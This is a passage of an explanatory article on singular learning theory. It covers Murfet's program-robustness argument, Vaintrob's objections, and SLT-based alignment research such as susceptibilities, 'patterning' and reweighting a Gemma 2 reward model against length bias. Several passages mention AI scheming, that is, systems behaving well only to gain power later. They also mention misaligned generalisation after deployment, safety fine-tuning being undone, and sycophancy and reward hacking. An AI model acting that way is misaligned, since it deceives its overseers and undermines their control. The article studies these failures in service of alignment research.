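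Suppose a machine misreads two symbols of a program with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and the loss grows as the square of the damage to the output. If both symbols are essential, the loss is about e₁² + e₂² and λ = 1. If either symbol is enough on its own, the output goes wrong only when the machine misreads both, so the loss is about e₁²e₂² and λ = 1/2. A shorter program that uses only the first symbol has a loss of e₁² and also λ = 1/2, but it has multiplicity 1, while the redundant program has multiplicity 2. The posterior therefore gives slightly more weight to the longer program, which still produces the right output when the machine misreads one symbol.

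Murfet compared this to giving someone instructions. Making them short is pointless if they are so fragile that nobody can carry them out reliably. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops the idea formally. It relates the shape of the loss around a program to the combinations of errors that affect its output, and so to the program's internal structure.

Murfet warned that the setting isn't meant as a direct analogy for neural networks, but he saw a resemblance to backup heads, which are attention heads in language models that take over when another head stops working. He speculated that networks may also benefit from redundancy in important computations.

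A reader who commented on *Simple versus Short* went further and inferred that training tends to select programs robust to errors in their inputs. The reader had begun using this to think about whether training would select schemers, systems that behave well only to gain power later. Murfet's result doesn't support that step, because it concerns errors in a program's code, in a Bayesian setting, and doesn't show whether a schemer would be more or less robust than an honest system.

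The theory shows that one can't infer that training will favour a dangerous program just because it is shorter. Murfet told Filan that treating the bias as description length was "simply wrong", though the concern might still be justified on other grounds.

### Vaintrob's objection

Everything so far assumes that λ is the right number at realistic amounts of data. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob disputes this in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, published by October 2025. He accepts that Watanabe's theorems are correct and that Bayesian learning is a good model to study. But he objects that the theorems hold for a fixed network as the amount of data, n, goes to infinity. Real networks have so many parameters that approaching this limit may, in the worst case, require an amount of data exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

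He also objects that exact singularities are fragile. In the one-neuron network, the loss w²q² has λ = 1/2 because its lines of best parameters cross. Adding a tiny term δ(w² + q²), with δ equal to one millionth, removes the crossing, leaves a single point as the minimum, and raises λ to 1. With n examples, the posterior is sensitive to differences in loss of about 1/n. Well below a million examples, the added term has almost no effect and the posterior behaves as though λ were still 1/2. It settles at 1 only well above a trillion. For any ordinary dataset, the right value therefore comes from the approximate singularity rather than the exact theorem. Vaintrob allows that such cases exist, but says one has to show when they occur.

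He gives two examples that he thinks no approximate singularity can adequately describe. The first is modular addition in a wide network trained with squared error. Physicists have analysed it with mean-field theory, which describes the typical behaviour of many neurons rather than each one's exact position. To a first approximation, each neuron's input weights are a random sample from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer because the neurons' errors average out. The free energy then depends mainly on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution. The quantity corresponding to λ isn't a rational number, whereas an LLC must be. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirmed the mean-field predictions.

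The other example is a network that multiplies two matrices to approximate a target matrix. SLT's prediction here depends on the target's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. If some are exactly zero and there is enough data to detect all the others, SLT gives the right free energy. But in weight matrices from real networks, most singular values fall gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to 1/i^α for α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.5, the hundredth is a tenth of the first and the hundred-and-first is almost the same size as the hundredth, so there is no natural place to start treating them as zero. Vaintrob says SLT then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, though he leaves out most of the calculation.

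He concludes that the good experiments in this field are thermodynamic measurements, like measuring a material's heat capacity. They show how the loss responds to small changes in the weights or the data, and they would remain valid even if no singularity were involved. He includes among these experiments his own work with Nina Panickssery, in which the estimated LLC tracked the description length of the algorithms that networks learned for modular addition. He thinks such results are valuable but don't confirm SLT.

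Vaintrob tried to quantify the problem in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, published by June 2026. In the example, a network with 128 hidden neurons and 256 weights learns to output zero for every input. Its output is a sum of increasingly complicated patterns whose sizes shrink exponentially, so each new pattern affects the loss only once there is vastly more data. The estimated LLC therefore rises slowly as the amount of data grows. Vaintrob gave the true value as 64 and calculated that the estimate would reach it only with more data than the visible universe could hold.

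The figure of 64 was wrong, as Benjamin Gerraty, a PhD student at the University of Melbourne who works on SLT, pointed out in the discussion of *Learning zero* and Watanabe pointed out by email. Shrinking all the input weights together suppresses most of the patterns at once, and a calculation along these lines puts the true value below 6. Vaintrob conceded the mistake but maintained that the basic problem remained. The correction weakens his example, because far fewer patterns have to become visible for the estimate to reach 6 than to reach 64. Gerraty also gave examples, including some networks with ReLU neurons, where the LLC doesn't grow with the width, so the data needed may not grow with it either. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. His objection now looks strong for some architectures but unproven for others.

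Skalse had raised a similar worry with Murfet in 2023. Murfet replied that only experiments can settle whether a large-n formula works at a given n. He added that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in the toy model with pentagons and hexagons, but this is one tiny model and so weak evidence about large networks.

In the interview Murfet gave a different defence, close to Vaintrob's own position. He argued that the LLC is meaningful without the posterior because it describes how the loss changes when one perturbs the weights. If the LLC keeps changing in step with structure that researchers can verify by other means, he expected the missing proof about SGD to seem "a little bit academic". This defence may justify using the LLC to study development, but it does not support claims about generalisation. The λ/n theorem depends on both the posterior and the limit, so without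 them only experiments such as those on grokking can show whether a lower LLC estimate goes with a lower test error.

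## Whether it helps to align AI systems

Filan asked how SLT could help prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Murfet began with a reason to think that current alignment methods could fail. He credited this form of the argument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in a 2022 blog post that "capabilities generalize further than alignment".

### From data to structure

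Murfet started from the observation that large networks of different sizes, trained separately, tend to learn similar representations. The networks have their data in common, so he inferred that structure in the data largely determines structure in the trained model. He told Filan that he and many others were coming to believe this, but that nobody quite knew what the universal process was.

Most alignment methods also work through the data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety fine-tuning trains it further on examples of good behaviour. Murfet described these methods as attempts to "engineer the data distribution" so that training produces a network with the right properties.

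But some patterns explain far more of the data than others. Soares's example was arithmetic, which applies wherever there is something to count. Murfet suggested that a network may encode such patterns more deeply in its structure, but added that this is an open theoretical question. His main evidence was that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

Reasoning and planning might be deep patterns of this kind, while the behaviour that RLHF adds might be shallow. If the data change sharply, for instance when a model moves from training to deployment, the shallow structures may break while the deep ones survive. The system would still be capable but would no longer do what its developers intended.

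The last two steps are the weakest. A network may not keep a pattern under pressure just because it learned it early, and good behaviour may itself draw on patterns found throughout human writing. Filan thought that some of the more optimistic researchers believe the key to alignment is already in the data and one only has to use it.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, sets out the argument at length. It cites experiments in which researchers easily undid safety fine-tuning, which is consistent with the idea that such fine-tuning is shallow. It adds that alignment can also fail because the model never learns the intended behaviour. This could happen if the aligned solution fits the data best but is complex, and a simpler, misaligned one fits almost as well. By the free energy formula, the posterior then favours the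 misaligned solution until there are enough examples. If the LLCs differ by 1,000 and the losses by 0.001, the aligned solution becomes favoured only after about 17 million examples, ignoring lower-order terms. The paper calls this a proof of concept, since it matters for real training only if SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior.

Murfet said a solution would need two things. The first is a way to trace how structure in the data becomes structure in the model. This alone would produce only "a big list of circuits", so the second is a measure of which structures are robust and which would break if the data changed. He thought SLT could eventually supply such measures, because stability is a geometric question, but he called this a motivating story without much support yet.

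### Measuring how a model responds to its data

One tool Murfet had in mind was the singular fluctuation, the ν in the formula for the Gibbs error. When a trained network's weights vary slightly, as the posterior allows, the loss on each training example rises and falls, and the losses on some pairs of examples tend to move together. The covariances for all pairs therefore contain information about how the network treats its data. The singular fluctuation is related to these covariances, and Murfet expected such correlations to reveal finer structure than the LLC, which is a single number. He warned that researchers understood the singular fluctuation much less well than the LLC. They had no bounds on it and few known values to check estimates against.

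Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used covariances of a similar kind to measure how data affect the parts of a network. They pick a quantity φ to observe, such as the rise in loss when only the weights of one attention head vary. They then ask how fast the posterior average of φ would change if the training data shifted slightly towards something else, such as computer code. This rate, suitably scaled, is the susceptibility, and it equals

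χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and the covariance is over the posterior for the original data.

A simple calculation shows how a covariance can predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between two settings of the weights that have the same overall loss. At the first, φ is 0.2 and the loss on one example is 0.1. At the second, φ is 0.4 and the loss on that example is 0.5. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02, and giving the example more weight should lower the average of φ. With one extra unit of weight, the first setting's share of the posterior rises from 50% to 60%, because it fits the example better. The average of φ falls from 0.300 to 0.280, as predicted. Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of many changes to the data from one set of samples around one trained network.

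Baker and colleagues tried this on the two-layer, three-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. They measured how each of the 16 attention heads responded to individual tokens in their contexts, then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the rows of a table differ. The analysis separated the induction circuit from the other heads without any information about what each head did. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so the result is more a check on the method than a discovery. The signal was also small. In later measurements on the same model, the component that tracks induction accounted for about 2% of the variation.

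### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities show how a change in the data alters a model, one can also ask which change in the data would produce a wanted alteration. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. Let dh be a small change in the data, dμ the resulting change in the observed quantities, and χ the table of susceptibilities. Then, leaving out a scale factor,

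dμ = χ·dh, so dh = χ⁺·dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted response, or comes closest to it.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the same small model. They scored each training token by how strongly it engaged the circuit, then retrained models with the loss on high-scoring tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, training four models at each weight. Induction heads hardly formed at a weight of zero. They formed earlier at weights of two and four, and models trained at four often had three induction heads, while ordinary models had one or two.

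It isn't surprising that a network fails to learn a pattern that training ignores. The experiment does show that the scores pick out the right tokens, but calculating the scores took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

For the second experiment, a harder test, Wang and Murfet used a task from earlier work by Victoria Li and colleagues, in which a small transformer judges whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted strings show which rule it has learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

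Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the theory predicts that the posterior will favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities on 1,024 strings and compared models that had learned different rules. The strings that most raised the LLC of the nesting solution were correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))". The strings that most raised the LLC of the counting solution mostly had two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and had a running count with more closing than opening parentheses for much of their length.

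They then made two new training sets, each with many extra strings of one type, and trained 100 models on each set and on the original. The models trained on the original data were right about the omitted strings 31% of the time on average. The models trained with extra almost-nested strings averaged 0.4%, and all 100 of them learned to count. The models trained with extra almost-equal strings averaged 49.7%.

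Both rules give the same answer on every string that Wang and Murfet added, yet the additions changed how models behaved on strings they had never seen. This is the kind of control over generalisation that Murfet's argument calls for. The explanation for the change is less well supported. As predicted, the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged. The almost-equal strings should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, especially nesting. The models still moved in the intended direction, though not by the predicted mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

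### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applies the method to a practical problem with reward models, the networks that RLHF usually relies on to score answers. Reward models learn from human comparisons, and they tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers whatever their content. In open datasets the preferred answer is the longer one in 56 to 63% of pairs, and training exaggerates this mild imbalance.

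The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of answers. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The better answer is longer or more formatted on the Easy split, both answers have the same style on the Normal split, and the worse answer is longer or more formatted on the Hard split. The model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

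They asked for a change that would raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and the pseudo-inverse turned this request into a weight for each training pair. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Retraining on the reweighted data gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| RM-Bench split | Original data | Reweighted data | Change in points |
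|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | −0.4 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. Normal and overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not get better at judging content. The gain on Hard is about as large as the best gain Wang and colleagues found for SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained model without retraining it. More and better data can raise the Hard score much further. A reward model of similar size, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 86.5%.

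The reweighting also had a bad side effect. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to help. On the Easy version of these, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred answers were long. When the researchers set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13 and the gain on Hard remained, which confirmed that the lower weights on these pairs had caused much of the drop.

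A more detailed target, with separate requests for each type of question, avoided the side effect. It raised the score by 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lowered it by 4.3 points on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the first target had lowered it by 1.4.

The first set of weights also raised scores on other models without new measurements. It added 16.0 points on Hard for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 13.6 for the 27-billion one, but only 2.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights within a model family avoids repeating the susceptibility measurements, which took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

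Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and that they looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so no benchmark was wholly independent. They also acknowledge that the relation between their SGLD samples and the true posterior is not well understood theoretically. This is a more serious concern because Ji and colleagues found that the ordinary sampler moved far from the trained parameters in Pythia-1B, although Wang and colleagues used an adaptive version with a strong pull. The retraining shows that the weights were useful in this case, even if it is unclear what the sampler was measuring.

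*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a related problem. A susceptibility is an average over a posterior around the current weights. It doesn't record how the network responds to further training, and the framework doesn't address whether that response would be the same across runs. The retraining experiments give a partial answer. The gain on Hard had a standard error of only 1.2 points over five runs, but in the parentheses task the almost-equal strings only changed the odds of learning each rule, and individual models still learned different ones.

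These studies make progress on the first of Murfet's two requirements, tracing structure from data to model, but do little for the second. Neither tests whether the new behaviour would survive further training on different data, which is where Soares expects alignment to fail.

### Objections to the agenda

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment, considers developmental interpretability one of the most interesting agendas in the field, partly because it balances theory and experiment. Kosoy's first reservation was that it focused on phase transitions, when generalisation seemed more important. An alignment method has to generalise correctly, and a universal theory of generalisation might even help an AI infer human values from human behaviour. The programme has since moved in this direction with patterning, whose experiments target how a model generalises and don't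 depend on finding stages.

Kosoy also thought SLT was missing two things. The first is a link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out exactly for a large model. Wang and Murfet count their results as evidence for such a link, because interventions derived from the posterior had roughly the predicted effects under SGD. This gives the link some support but doesn't explain when it would fail. The second is an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models, a gap Murfet had also conceded to Skalse. Kosoy thought that with both, SLT would be the theory of deep learning.

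Another objection is that alignment may not need theory, since experiment alone has brought machine learning this far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that tinkering was enough for steam engines until engineers pushed them to extreme pressures, when fatal accidents made a theory of heat necessary. This history shows that theory became useful, but not that it was needed in advance, because engineers could learn from explosions and build again. The case for developing alignment theory in advance depends on the claim that some AI accidents would be irreversible.

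Filan raised the worry that a good theory of deep learning might be as useful for building dangerous systems as for making them safe. Murfet said he was very uncertain about this, and that his answer could look foolish within six months. His answer depended on whether progress in capabilities needs deep insight. If it doesn't, powerful systems will arrive anyway and the theory adds little danger. If progress stalls until someone finds a better theory, singular learning theory might help it resume, and he would have to reconsider. He leaned towards going ahead with the research, because it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have averted it.

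Filan pointed out that it also matters whether a lack of theory is holding alignment back. Murfet suspected that it is. He thought that progress in capabilities had needed essentially no theory, because large learning machines "want to work", and that this success was no reason to expect alignment to be as easy.

Progress has not stalled since then, so by Murfet's own reasoning the worry is now weaker. Patterning makes it more concrete, though. The induction experiment sped up the formation of a useful ability, and a method that can target the loss on any benchmark could also target a capabilities benchmark.

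### Resolution

In June 2026, Murfet and others from Timaeus helped to found Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent. Its most senior founder, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of its research. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving later gave it a $160 million grant. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs.

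The founders describe their research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and SLT is one of them. They write that SLT might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, "but not the settings for those knobs", meaning what the behaviour should be. They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, such as having two AIs debate in front of a judge.

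The reward-model study could take its settings from RM-Bench, an existing test that varies style and keeps content fixed. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) to be harder to specify, because both are harder to separate from the signs of a good answer.
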